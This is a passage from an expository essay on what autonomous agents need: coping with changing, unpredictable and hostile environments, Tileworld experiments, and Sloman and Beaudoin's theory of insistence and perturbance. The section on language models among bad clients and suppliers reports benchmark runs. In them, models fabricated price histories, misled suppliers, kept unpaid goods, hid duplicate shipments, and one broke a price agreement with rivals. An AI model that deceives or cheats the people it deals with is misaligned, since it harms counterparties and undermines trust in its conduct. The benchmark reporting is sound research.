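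- It is partly *unpredictable*, so the agent can't work out from what it knows everything that will happen.
- It is partly *outside the agent's control*, so there are things the agent can neither bring about nor prevent.
- It is *unfriendly*, which here means only that nobody has arranged it to suit the agent's motives.

Each property can occur without the other three. A greenhouse whose vents open and close on a timer changes all day, but the gardener knows the timetable, can override it, and set it up for her own tomatoes. A guest looking for the corkscrew in a holiday cottage can't predict which kitchen drawer holds it, but nothing moves while he looks, he may open any drawer, and the owner stocked them for his benefit. A clerk whose manager has locked the office thermostat at 20 degrees can't control the temperature, but it never changes, she knows what it will be, and she would have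 chosen 20 herself. A tall man who buys a house with low worktops has a kitchen designed for a shorter cook, but it stays as it is, it holds no surprises, and he can rebuild it.

The last three properties depend on the agent as well as the world. The buses are more predictable to someone who has read the timetable, and the worktops that are too low for the tall man may suit his daughter.

### Indifference, competition and opposition

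Suppose a woman is selling cakes at a village fête. Rain keeps some customers away. The next stall also sells cakes and takes half her trade. A neighbour with a grudge is telling people that her cakes made his family ill. The rain is *indifferent* to her motives, the other stallholder *competes* with her, and the neighbour deliberately *opposes* her.

We can tell these apart by imagining that she changes her goal. If she sold jam instead, it would rain just as hard. The other stallholder would no longer be in her way, since he only wanted to sell cakes. The neighbour would start telling people about the jam.

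Agents can compete without meaning each other harm. Ferguson (1992) describes *TouringMachines*, a design for agents that navigate among other moving agents. He argues that goals will inevitably conflict when agents with incomplete knowledge need the same limited resources. He adds that foreseeing every conflict would be too demanding, too complex or perhaps impossible, so the agents have to deal with conflicts as they arise.

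A fox is a rabbit's opponent, even though it has no grudge, because it is trying to catch the rabbit and will respond to whatever the rabbit does to escape. A moth that looks like bark has no intentions towards birds, but natural selection has made its wings hard for birds to see, and the effect on a hungry bird is much the same as that of a deliberate disguise.

### What each property demands

Because the world changes, the agent has to *monitor* it. The cake-seller's knowledge of the sky goes out of date while she is counting coins, so she has to look up now and then. Looking takes attention, so she also has to choose what to watch and how often.

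Unpredictability favours *incomplete plans*. Someone selling cakes can't sensibly decide at breakfast what to charge at four o'clock, because that depends on how many cakes are left. She can plan to cut the price late in the day and decide then by how much. Some decisions can't wait, though, because she has to bake the night before, without knowing what the weather will be.

An agent that lacks control over its environment must sometimes *revise its goals*. If a storm closes the fête, no change of method will sell sixty cakes there. She might take them to a café, or give up on making money and give them to friends. An agent that could only look for new means to the same goal would keep trying to sell the cakes at the closed fête.

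An agent in an unfriendly environment needs *readiness for danger and opportunity*. Nobody has arranged the cake-seller's surroundings for her, as adults who run a nursery do when they cover the electric sockets and put the toys within reach. A gust may lift her awning while she is serving, and a coach party may walk past while she is fetching more boxes, so she must be able to notice things unconnected with what she is doing. When she has competitors, she has a reason to act before the other stall does. When people oppose her, she must *guard against deception*. A man who asks for the council's pitch fee may not work for the council. She can ask for identification or telephone the organiser, but checking everybody this carefully would leave her no time to sell cakes.

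### Tileworld

Experiments can partly answer how often an agent should reconsider its plan. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a program for studying this question, in which a simulated robot moves around a grid and pushes tiles into holes. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear as the robot works, and experimenters can adjust both the robot and its world. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the right strategy for deciding when to reconsider depends largely on the kind of world the robot is in.

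David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They removed the tiles, so that the agent scored simply by reaching a hole before it vanished. Some holes were worth more than others. The agent could see the whole grid at no cost, but it couldn't foresee where the next hole would appear or how long it would last. Kinny and Georgeff varied three things:

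- **Rate of change**: how fast the world's clock ran compared with the agent's.
- **Planning cost**: how much of the agent's time it took to make a plan.
- **Commitment**: how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before planning again. The most cautious agent replanned after every step, and the boldest finished its plan first.

They measured each agent's *effectiveness*:

effectiveness = value of the holes the agent reached ÷ value of all the holes that appeared

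An agent that reached every hole in time would score 1.

Suppose a hole is ten steps away and each step takes one tick of the clock. If making a plan also takes one tick, a bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after 11 ticks, while a cautious one, which plans before each step, takes 20. If making a plan takes four ticks, the bold agent takes 14 and the cautious one takes 50. In a world that changes slowly, the hole will probably still be there, and the extra planning only confirms the original plan. In a world that changes quickly, the hole may vanish after two steps, and the bold agent will still walk the remaining eight.

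The results fit this view. All the agents became less effective as the world changed faster. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed quickly and planning took little time. When planning took longer, cautious agents lost that advantage because the world kept changing during their extra planning.

Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept their plans until a particular event occurred. Bold agents became much more effective if they replanned whenever their target vanished, and also reacting when a nearer hole appeared helped further. These triggers work much like the override that Bratman, Israel and Pollack proposed.

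Watching for such events took no extra effort in these experiments because the agent always saw the whole grid. A cook with pans in two rooms has to walk between them to check whether one has boiled over, so monitoring probably helps more in Tileworld than it would in a kitchen.

Tileworld is also unfriendly only in the sense of being indifferent to the agent. Holes can vanish before the agent reaches them, but its approach never causes this. If every hole closed when the agent came within two squares, the agent would score nothing, however often it replanned.

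### Cognition as a response to complexity

In *Naturalism and teleology*, a chapter from a book first published in 1996, Godfrey-Smith (2012) argues that minds exist because of the demands of the environment. His *environmental complexity thesis* is that "the function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity". An environment is complex, roughly, if it can be in many different states. The function of cognition is the effect that explains why animals have it, just as pumping blood explains why they have hearts. A reviewer in Times Higher Education notes that the thesis doesn't depend on any particular theory of how cognitive mechanisms work.

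Cognition is worthwhile in a varied environment only if the animal has cues to which state the environment is in. Some water fleas, for instance, grow spines when they detect chemicals from a predator. In an example with invented numbers, a quarter of ponds contain predators. In those ponds, a flea with spines leaves 8 offspring and a flea without them leaves none. In safe ponds, a flea without spines leaves 10 and a flea with them leaves 6, because growing spines takes resources. The flea can detect the predator's scent, which is present in 90% of dangerous ponds, but a similar scent is present in 10% of safe ones. It can also detect ripples, which occur in 80% of dangerous ponds and 10% of safe ones. The two cues are independent.

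| When the flea grows spines | Average offspring if predators leave a scent | Average offspring if predators hide their scent |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Always | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| If it detects the scent | 9.00 | 7.40 |
| If it detects the scent or ripples | 8.89 | 8.57 |

When the scent is a reliable sign of predators, the flexible flea does better than either of the inflexible ones. If predators evolve to hide their scent, so that it is no more common in dangerous ponds than in safe ones, a flea that relies on scent alone does slightly worse than one that never grows spines. A flea that uses both cues does slightly worse than one that relies on scent alone while the scent is reliable, because it has more false alarms, but it does much better once the scent is useless.

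Real organisms even simpler than water fleas provide some evidence for the thesis. Lyon writes in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* that microbiologists already take the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are. But she warns that the number isn't always a good guide to how complex the bacterium's behaviour is. The evidence supports the thesis only if we treat what bacteria do as cognition, or at least as something like it.

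Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, object that the thesis may be poorly suited to explaining how animal bodies first came to be organised. An animal can't respond flexibly to its surroundings until its body can sense and move as a unit, and the need for that co-ordination may come as much from inside the animal as from outside.

The thesis may also understate how much organisms change their surroundings. Bedau (1996) takes up this question in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, a discussion of Godfrey-Smith's book. A beaver deals with a variable river partly by building a dam, which makes the river less variable. A theory of agency should therefore count changing the environment as a possible design, along with monitoring it and planning around it.

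### Sterelny's hostile world

*Thought in a hostile world* (Sterelny, 2003) adds that enemies and competitors harm an animal directly, by biting it or taking its food, and also make it harder for the animal to find out what is going on, because they hide, lie and pass themselves off as something else. The predators that hide their scent are an example.

In *The Natural History of Desire*, Spurrett explains that Sterelny begins with *detection systems*, which connect a cue directly to a response. A frog that snaps its tongue at any small moving thing has one. Such systems work well in a *transparent* environment, where an animal can directly detect whatever matters to it. In other environments, selection can favour *robust tracking*, or following the same thing by several cues. It can also favour *response breadth*, where the animal's internal state can lead to many behaviours. Sterelny calls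 a state that isn't tied to one response a *decoupled representation*, and regards it as an early form of belief.

Hostility is a good reason for robust tracking. An opponent gains most by hiding or faking the cue that others rely on, and several cues are harder to fake than one. A stick insect looks like a twig, but it would also have to smell and taste like one to fool a predator that checked those cues too.

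The link with response breadth is weaker. A burglar alarm with three sensors tracks burglars robustly, but its only response is to ring. Perhaps the missing reason for the link is that opponents can exploit a fixed response. Beaters on a pheasant shoot rely on the birds flying up when disturbed, so a pheasant that sometimes stayed on the ground would be harder to shoot.

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, questions whether response breadth is the right test for decoupled representation. Sterelny's example is a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle and may hide, prepare to fight or just become more alert. But the monkey might have three more specific perceptions, such as "eagle overhead" and "eagle far away", each with its own fixed response. Sterelny answers that the representation of an eagle as such, at least, has no fixed response. Papineau accepts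 this but suggests that a representation should instead count as decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when the animal has different motives. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree may rest in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry.

By this test, decoupling may be much more common than Sterelny thinks. He suggests that it may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's mental states. Papineau replies that rats may have it too, depending on how they learn. A rat that has only linked a bell with pressing a lever will press whenever the bell rings, but a rat that has learned that pressing brings food will press only when it wants food, and could learn to pull a chain at the same bell when it is thirsty. Papineau argues that Sterelny's own account of experiments on rats implies that they learn in the second way.

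If Papineau is right, an animal could need decoupled representations without having any enemies. Even in a safe orchard, it would benefit from knowing where the tree was both when hungry and when hot. On his view, the need comes from having several motives, which is a different requirement of autonomous agency. Hostility then mainly explains why the animal checks more than one cue.

Accounts of how human cognition evolved are also hard to test. Browne's *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, a critical notice of Sterelny's book, opens by quoting the view that such work consists of speculation and inventive stories, some of which may be true, though nobody knows how to find out. This is a serious difficulty for a history of the mind, but it matters less to a designer, who can test today whether relying on a single cue is dangerous among opponents.

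### Is unfriendliness a kind of unpredictability?

Unpredictability and unfriendliness are distinct properties of an environment. A crocodile that lies at the same ford every evening is predictable but unfriendly, and even an antelope that knew its habits perfectly would have to drink somewhere else. An aunt who sends her nephew money whenever she feels like it, in amounts he can't guess, is unpredictable but friendly. A better forecast would help the nephew plan his spending, but it would not make the crocodile less ready to attack.

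This doesn't settle whether unfriendliness is a separate requirement, because two conditions might call for the same abilities. An antelope that can plan around a flooded ford can plan around the crocodile in the same way. The nephew needs the same readiness that lets anyone make use of a coin found in the street. If predictable enemies call only for ordinary planning, other enemies seem to be harder to deal with only because they are hard to predict.

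That reply works for enemies that behave the same way whatever the agent does, but it is less convincing for enemies that adapt. It doesn't rain more often on people who have stopped carrying umbrellas, but pickpockets do go for people who have stopped checking their pockets. In an indifferent world, an agent can look for the policy π with the highest value of

Σ p(s) · u(π, s),

where p(s) is the probability that the world is in state s, and u(π, s) is how well the policy does in that state. The probabilities are the same whichever policy the agent picks. An opponent who learns the policy can make the states in which it does badly more likely, so p(s) becomes p(s | π). A cue that has been right nineteen times out of twenty may stop working because the agent has started to rely on it.

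In principle, p(s | π) can cover an opponent's behaviour as well as the weather, but the agent then has to predict somebody who is trying to predict it. Unlike an indifferent world, an opponent also gives the agent a reason to conceal its plans or be unpredictable, which is why a footballer varies where she aims her penalties.

Adaptive opposition therefore seems to be a separate requirement. An agent that can already handle change, unpredictability and lack of control needs little extra machinery to cope with an indifferent environment. Indifference is still what makes those three conditions matter, because if the world changed unpredictably but always in the agent's favour, the agent could do nothing and be perfectly well off. Competition falls between indifference and adaptive opposition, because the other stallholder may cut his prices in response to the cake-seller's without trying to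 deceive her.

### Language models among bad clients and suppliers

In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models ran a simulated company for a year, three times each. A model started with $200,000, eight employees and a choice of contracts from six clients. About a third of the clients were adversarial. Once a model accepted one of their contracts, the work at least tripled, which made the deadline almost impossible to meet. Missing it cost the company 35% of the advertised reward. These clients offered good money, so the models couldn't identify them by price. The models could see only their last twenty turns and any notes they had written for themselves.

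Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each finished with an average of more than $1 million. Two other models made a profit on average, and the remaining seven finished with less than they started with. He and colleagues attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to a failure to detect adversarial clients. These clients issued 32% of the contracts on the market, and half the models accepted their contracts at a higher rate than that. The top three noticed that the work had grown after they accepted a contract and wrote rules against dealing with those clients again.

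Some models recorded a risk and took it anyway. Grok 4.20 noted that it was running out of cash. With six days' money left, it then took a contract from a client for whom it had never successfully completed one. Even Opus once accepted work from a client it had blacklisted.

The test was fairly lenient. The instructions warned that not all clients were reliable, and a model could list its successes and failures with each one by running a single command. The adversarial clients never changed their methods, so they were more like the crocodile than the pickpocket, and a model could avoid them by keeping good records. The experiment shows that many models of early 2026 didn't do this reliably, but it is little evidence of how they would cope with an opponent that adapts.

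Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. Suppliers may try to exploit it, deliveries fail, and customers demand refunds. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 did poorly mainly because it trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

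Newer models earn much more. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged a final balance of just over $8,000 early in 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average. The final balance also depends on pricing and on keeping the machine stocked, so the improvement can't all be attributed to better handling of dishonest suppliers.

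In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models also cheated the suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about what they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Another version of the test has several models compete, so each faces opponents that can adapt. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that they all keep to a minimum price, but soon sold below it. A rival that trusted the suggestion would have kept its prices up, which would have made undercutting it more profitable.

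## Interruption, attention and loss of control

An agent that runs a vending machine against dishonest rivals has to watch their prices while it orders stock and answers customers. It should interrupt an order if a rival undercuts it, but if it stopped for every email it would never order anything. Any agent that faces all the requirements together has this problem, because it has several motives, little time, and no way to know in advance when something more important will come up. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that people can't function properly if they are continually interrupted. People choose to allow some interruptions, but others take over their attention whether they allow them or not.

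### Simon's interrupt system

The psychologist Ulric Neisser complained in 1963 that human thinking is tied to feeling and serves many motives at once, while computer models of thinking had neither property. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, accepted that most of these models had a single top-level goal, but thought he could fix this while still assuming that the mind is basically a *serial processor*, which does only a few things at a time. He put the limit at about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words, in any tenth of a second.

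A serial processor can serve several goals by *queuing*, which means finishing with one before starting the next. It may finish with a goal because it has achieved the goal, done well enough, run out of time, or run out of methods to try. Queuing works if the goals together need only a small part of the agent's time, and if each goal arises early enough to be met. An animal that gets hungry an hour before it would starve is safe only if it can be sure of finding food within the hour.

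Queuing does not help when a person must react at once, such as when a branch cracks overhead. Simon therefore added an *interrupt system*. Part of the mind must monitor for urgent conditions almost continuously while the main program runs, and it must be able to make the processor abandon or postpone that program. Simon listed three sources of interruption: sudden events in the environment, bodily needs, and associations in memory, as when a remark about trains reminds someone of an unpaid fine.

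Simon held that much of what people call emotion is this system at work, and that most interruptions are useful. For example, a trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and begins a long, organised response. Interruption becomes disruptive when the stimulus is so intense and persistent that it keeps interrupting the response to it, as when a smoke alarm is so loud that nobody can phone the fire brigade. Practice usually reduces interruption, so a skilled cyclist can hold a conversation that a novice would keep breaking off to attend to the road.

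Sloman, Croucher and Beaudoin kept Simon's starting point but changed much of the mechanism. They added insistence, a general measure of a motive's power to get attention, which Simon lacked although he gave each bodily drive a threshold at which it interrupts. Their design also allows more parallel processing, so an agent can monitor its own thinking while it thinks. They don't equate emotion with interruption, because a motive can affect thinking without interrupting it. For example, a man waiting for medical test results may work through his tax return without a break but still take twice as long as usual.

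### The course of a motive

Suppose a woman is writing a letter when toast starts to burn in the kitchen. In their design, the motive of finding out what is burning goes through these stages:

1. *Generation.* A mechanism that detects smells produces the motive while her management processes are still busy with the letter.
2. *Insistence.* A quick rule gives the motive a level of insistence. Burning smells get a high level, whatever is burning.
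3. *Filtering.* A filter compares the insistence with a threshold. If the insistence is too low, she carries on writing and never notices that she has the motive. If it is high enough, the motive *surfaces*, which means that her management processes consider it.
4. *Assessment.* She judges how important and urgent it is, and what it would cost to deal with.
5. *Scheduling.* She decides whether to think about it now or finish her sentence.
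6. *Planning.* She recalls a plan or makes one, perhaps working out only the first few steps.
7. *Action or rejection.* She goes to the kitchen, puts it off, or decides that it's only the neighbour's bonfire. If she rejects the motive, the smell may produce it again a minute later.

The order can vary. In Beaudoin and Sloman's account, a very insistent motive can reach planning without any assessment, so the woman may stand up before she has considered whether the smell matters.

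Insistence has to be a rough estimate because the filter protects the management processes. If the agent had to think about a motive to decide whether it deserved thought, the motive would already have interrupted her. The threshold also varies with what the agent is doing. In Beaudoin and colleagues' example, a hungry robot under attack might not notice its motive to approach a source of energy. They add that comparing one number with one threshold is a simplification, because a mind could have different rules for different matters. A parent, for instance, might learn to let through anything that looks like a threat to their child.

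### A baby near a ditch

The robot nursemaid, with illustrative numbers, shows how a filter can go wrong. A baby called Dot has enough charge for 60 seconds. The nursemaid needs 20 seconds to plan the recharge and a nanny needs 35 to carry it out, which leaves five to spare. Each interruption during the planning delays the recharge by four seconds, but an interruption after the planning causes no delay. Meanwhile, Pip is eight metres from a ditch and walking towards it at a metre every five seconds, so Pip will fall in after 40 seconds. A nanny can reach Pip 20 seconds after Pip gets the nursemaid's attention. Gus is playing three metres from another ditch and getting no closer.

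The nannies set insistence by a simple rule:

insistence = 10 − distance from the nearest ditch in metres.

Gus has an insistence of 7, while Pip's starts at 2 and rises by 1 every five seconds. A report surfaces if its insistence is at least as high as the threshold.

| Threshold | Pip surfaces after | A nanny reaches Pip after | Pip | Gus | Dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 seconds | 50 seconds | Falls in | Doesn't interrupt | Recharged after 55 seconds |
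| 5 | 15 seconds | 35 seconds | Saved | Interrupts needlessly | Would need 63 seconds, so runs out |

The nursemaid misses an emergency at the higher threshold. At the lower one, it saves Pip, but Gus's needless interruption prevents Dot from being recharged. If Gus had been elsewhere, the nursemaid would have saved both with a second to spare.

No threshold avoids both mistakes, because it must be 6 or lower for a nanny to reach Pip in time and higher than 7 to keep Gus from interrupting.

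A better rule could base insistence on how soon a baby will fall in:

insistence = 10 − (seconds before the fall ÷ 5),

with an insistence of 0 for a baby that isn't approaching a ditch. Pip's insistence would be the same as before and Gus's would be 0, so a threshold of 5 would now save everybody. But suppose Gus suddenly turned and walked towards the ditch at Pip's speed. His insistence would jump from 0 to 7, yet he would be only 15 seconds from the edge and the nanny would need 20. The old rule would have drawn attention to him earlier. The new rule may well make fewer mistakes overall, but it makes different ones.

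### Earworms, tics and good intentions

People also have motives whose insistence doesn't match their importance. Beaudoin and colleagues give the extreme case of an earworm, a tune that someone can't get out of their head. It can be insistent without being important, urgent or intense.

luccogzest gives several other examples. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may keep having thoughts of harming someone they love. These thoughts are very insistent but have very little intensity, since the person is horrified by them and has little or no tendency to act on them. A tic in Tourette syndrome can have high intensity, although the person may hardly think about it. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is also intense, but it may not be insistent once the hand is safe. Someone may sincerely judge that losing weight is important, yet seldom think about it and eat the same lunch as always.

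luccogzest adds *executive controllability* to these properties, the degree to which management and meta-management processes can regulate a motivator. Intensity alone doesn't determine this. A tired runner may have an intense motive to stop and still be able to keep going, while someone with a tic may find it much harder to suppress it.

Earworms are a difficulty for the theory because, if insistence comes from a quick estimate of importance and urgency, it isn't clear why a tune would be insistent. Perhaps repetition wrongly raises the estimate of importance. Or perhaps an earworm isn't a motivator at all, because it involves no evaluation, and thoughts can hold attention in some other way. Beaudoin and colleagues take the example to show that there is no sharp line between cognition and emotion. But if whatever holds attention counts as insistent, then calling a thought insistent doesn't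 explain why it keeps coming back, and the theory still needs an account of how the mind sets insistence.

Insistence is a disposition, so a motive can be insistent without disrupting anything. A woman's worry that she left the oven on is still insistent while she runs from a dog, but the filter's threshold is too high for it to get through. The worry may return as soon as she has shut the gate.

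### Alarms and the three layers

The architecture behind this account is H-CogAff, Sloman and colleagues' design for a human-like mind. It has three layers:

- *Reactive processes* respond quickly to the surroundings and to some of the agent's own thoughts. Many can run in parallel, and they generate motivators without waiting for the other layers.
- *Management processes* interpret situations, assess motives, plan and decide.
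- *Meta-management processes* monitor and control the management processes. They might notice that the agent has been going over the same decision for an hour, or put off a new goal until after lunch.

Beaudoin and colleagues warn that the boundaries aren't sharp and that the layers needn't correspond to layers of the brain.

H-CogAff also has *alarms*, which are control signals with effects throughout the architecture. An alarm can make the agent more vigilant, or make its thinking more careful or more concrete. In people it can also raise the heart rate. Perception triggers some alarms, as when a person sees an angry glare. Thoughts trigger others, as when someone booking a holiday realises that it clashes with their sister's wedding.

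An alarm, unlike a motive, need not be about anything in particular. A man who hears a crash downstairs at night may be tense and alert before he has any goal. If he stays on edge for hours after finding that the cat knocked over a vase, the alarm is still affecting his thinking even though he has nothing left to do.

### The argument for perturbance

A person in a state of perturbance has partly lost control of their attention. Beaudoin and colleagues quote a diary written during *limerence*, the attraction phase of romantic love. The writer complains that "every thought winds back to you", however hard they try to think of something else.

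Sloman and Croucher originally called this state emotion, and Sloman later called it "tertiary emotion". Beaudoin introduced the word "perturbance" in 1994 because researchers kept arguing about what "emotion" ought to mean.

Beaudoin and colleagues hold, following Sloman and Croucher, that minds designed to meet the requirements of autonomous agency will be subject to perturbance even though nobody designs it into them. We can set out the argument like this:

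1. The agent's world may change at any moment in ways that affect its motives, so it needs mechanisms that keep generating motives while its management processes are busy.
2. Its management processes can consider only a few motives at once.
3. It therefore needs a mechanism to decide which new motives may take up those processes.
4. This mechanism has to be quick and cheap, or it would use up the capacity it protects. It therefore relies on rough rules.
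5. Rough rules sometimes give high insistence to a motive that the agent has already rejected or wants to put off.
6. Meta-management can't reliably make such a motive less insistent or shut it out.
7. The agent is therefore liable to states in which insistent motives disrupt or bias its management processes even if meta-management tries to prevent it.

Beaudoin and colleagues compare perturbance to *thrashing* in a computer's operating system. When a computer runs more programs than fit in its memory, it moves some of their data to disk and fetches it back when needed. This helps up to a point, but with too many programs the computer spends most of its time moving data and the programs make little progress. Thrashing results from the interaction of parts that each do something useful, without any engineer having written a routine for it.

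The analogy supports the claim that a mind can have perturbance without any part designed to produce it. It explains the cause less well, because thrashing comes from having too many tasks, while a single infatuation can take over a person's mind in an otherwise empty week. Overload may explain why a busy parent can't concentrate, but the lover's difficulty seems to lie in step 6.

### Could a better design prevent it?

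An engineer might try to prevent perturbance with a better filter. A better rule can correct many mistakes, as with Gus and Pip. The agent could also record the motives it has rejected and block them until something changes.

Timothy Norman and Derek Long designed an agent with something like this ability. Their *Alarms* (1995) defines an "alarm" as a goal together with a function that gives its "intensity" at each moment. H-CogAff uses both words differently. Norman and Long's alarm always concerns a particular goal, and its intensity is a claim on attention, which is closer to what H-CogAff calls insistence.

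The intensity is zero before some earliest sensible time t₀. It then rises in a straight line until t₁, the latest time at which the agent can start and still meet the deadline:

i(t) = i₀ + (i₁ − i₀) × (t − t₀) ÷ (t₁ − t₀)

Here i₀ is the intensity at t₀, and i₁ is the maximum, which is higher for more important goals. Suppose a warehouse agent has to prepare an order of frozen food by noon. The job takes half an hour, and the food will spoil if the agent starts before eleven. The intensity therefore rises from eleven until half past eleven. If it rises from 0 to 2 and the threshold is 1, the agent turns its attention to the order at a quarter past eleven.

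All the goals share one threshold, which rises when the agent is busy. In Norman and Long's example, a customer arrives early, at time 20. The agent treats this as a danger to the goal of filling his order, so that goal's intensity jumps above the threshold and the agent starts on the order. The threshold then rises, so the restocking goal stays below it even after reaching full intensity at about time 35. The agent finishes the order at 38, the threshold falls, and the agent considers restocking at 50.

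When the agent takes on a goal, the goal's alarm becomes less intense and then gradually recovers. The agent sets the speed of recovery by predicting when it should next think about the goal. Unlike the writer of the diary, the agent can therefore put a goal out of mind for about as long as it likes, unless a danger or an opportunity turns up.

Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, developed the mechanism to prevent "cognitive overload", which closely resembles thrashing: the agent spends most of its effort on bookkeeping and search. Norman and Long acknowledge that an agent with this mechanism may still start a job too late if it underestimates how long the job will take.

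Quieting one goal at a time may also not be enough. A man whose wife has died may reach for a second cup, want to tell her about the neighbour's new car, and listen for her key in the door. These are separate motives, so quieting one would leave the others. A filter could block every motive connected with her, but that would include the motive to arrange her funeral. Separating the motives he needs to consider from the rest would take more analysis than a quick rule can provide.

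More parallelism would help in a different way, by making disruption rarer. An agent with plenty of spare capacity could carry on with its work while an insistent motive occupied some of that capacity. But the motive could still bias a decision. For example, a woman with all day to choose between two jobs may keep favouring the one in her former lover's city, even after resolving to ignore where he lives.

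If an agent's meta-management were strong enough to switch off any motive at will, the agent couldn't, by definition, be in a state of perturbance. The requirements don't rule out this ability. Beaudoin and colleagues give good reason to think that people lack it, but their evidence doesn't show that every autonomous agent must.

There may still be reasons not to build an agent that can switch off its motives at will. An exhausted father who could switch off his motive to check on a crying baby might sleep through a real emergency. Beaudoin and colleagues also suggest that showing limerence may be a hard-to-fake signal of commitment. If so, a lover who could end his infatuation whenever he liked would be a less reassuring partner, and evolution might have kept people's control over perturbance weak for that reason. This fits awkwardly with their claim that perturbance itself has no function.

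Beaudoin and colleagues derive only the *possibility* of perturbance from the requirements in one place, but in another they write that certain classes of agents will *necessarily* be subject to it. The argument supports the claim that agents are liable to perturbance if they have rough filters and incomplete control over those filters. For autonomous agents in general, it establishes only that perturbance is possible, because step 6 doesn't follow from the requirements. Even agents that are liable to perturbance may rarely experience it.

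### Grief

Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, used the theory to interpret grief. On this account, loving somebody involves an *attachment structure* spread throughout the mind. It includes motives concerning that person, mechanisms that generate more such motives, rules that make them insistent, and many habits and plans. This structure persists after the news of the person's death and keeps producing insistent motives that the mourner can no longer satisfy, which overload the limited management processes.

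Grief would then last as long as it takes to reorganise the structure. In *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?*, Beaudoin describes this reorganisation as slow work that itself needs limited mental resources. It may also prolong the distress, because the mourner has to think about the dead person to adjust, and doing so can keep the motives insistent. Limerence involves the opposite change, building an attachment structure. Both can last for months, so they are hard to fit into theories that treat emotions as episodes of a few hours at most.

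Wright and colleagues offered their architecture as an early step towards a design that could explain more, and did not claim that it is part of the causal structure of the human mind. Beaudoin's *More about the significance of mental perturbance* quotes a commentary by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who credited them with showing, in "relatively clear, and potentially testable terms", how grief is possible. This is a smaller achievement than showing how grief happens, but many accounts of emotion don't achieve it.

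In *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996) objected that Wright and colleagues reduced the role of grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglected its other possible functions. For example, visible grief might bring help from neighbours, whatever is happening in the mourner's mind. Both accounts could be true, because a process that reorganises the mind could also have social effects. In *Response to the Commentaries* (1996), Wright and colleagues acknowledged that their architecture did not yet accommodate some phenomena.

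In another commentary of the same title, Lloyd described working on his response while his one-year-old daughter played with a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose someone he loved, felt a pang of love for her, and stopped thinking about the paper. He called such feelings perturbances in Wright and colleagues' sense. His attention had certainly moved, but whether he had lost control of it depends on whether he could have kept working if he had tried. If he could easily have done so, this was an ordinary interruption.

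### How to test the theory

Some of the design exists as working programs. In 1997, Ian Wright and Sloman described MINDER1, a partial version of the architecture that operated in a simulated world. They reported that perturbance could emerge from the interaction of its parts, though they called the design only "protoemotional". Beaudoin and colleagues report that researchers have implemented many models based on H-CogAff. They call the architecture itself far from complete, and in 2020 they still listed detailed models of grief and limerence as future work. The programs are evidence that the mechanisms can produce this kind of state, but not that people's minds contain them.

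To test the theory in people, researchers would have to measure insistence separately from considered importance. They could show volunteers two imaginary bills, one for a small amount in red marked "final notice" and one for a large amount in plain type, and ask them to put both out of mind for an hour. The theory predicts that thoughts of the red bill will intrude more often than its importance warrants, even among volunteers who rate the large bill as more important. If intrusions followed the volunteers' considered ratings, there would be little reason to believe in a separate, quicker estimate. The volunteers must be trying not to think about the bills, because a thought they were happy to have wouldn't show a loss of control.

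The theory's predictions about mental effort are less definite. A demanding task should raise the filter's threshold and keep intrusions out, but it should also leave less capacity for meta-management, which might let more in. Daniel Wegner and Ralph Erber found in 1992 that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to respond to related prompts with a particular word when they were trying not to think of it than when they were trying to concentrate on it. This suggests that time pressure can weaken control, though suppressing a word is very different from suppressing thoughts of a husband's death or an unpaid bill. Unless the theory specifies how the two effects combine, it could accommodate almost any result. Slides by Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka list how the mind manages insistence as an open question.

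The account of grief makes the more specific prediction that, if mourners have to reorganise many separate habits and plans, their intrusive thoughts should depend on which ones they have already revised. A widow who has cooked for one every night since the funeral might get through dinner fairly calmly but break down a year later on her first trip to the seaside. If grief simply faded with time, the trip should be no harder for her than dinner.

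Researchers could use programs to test whether an agent must be liable to lose control in order to stay alert. They could give three simulated nursemaids the same nursery and processing power. One would have a rough filter that it couldn't override, another would have Norman's mechanism, and the third would be able to switch off any motive it chose. The researchers could then count how many babies each nursemaid lost and how often a motive it had rejected disrupted its planning. If the nursemaid that could switch off its motives lost no more babies than the others, that would be evidence that an agent can meet the requirements of autonomous agency without being liable to perturbance.

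## How agentic requirements differ from cognitive ones

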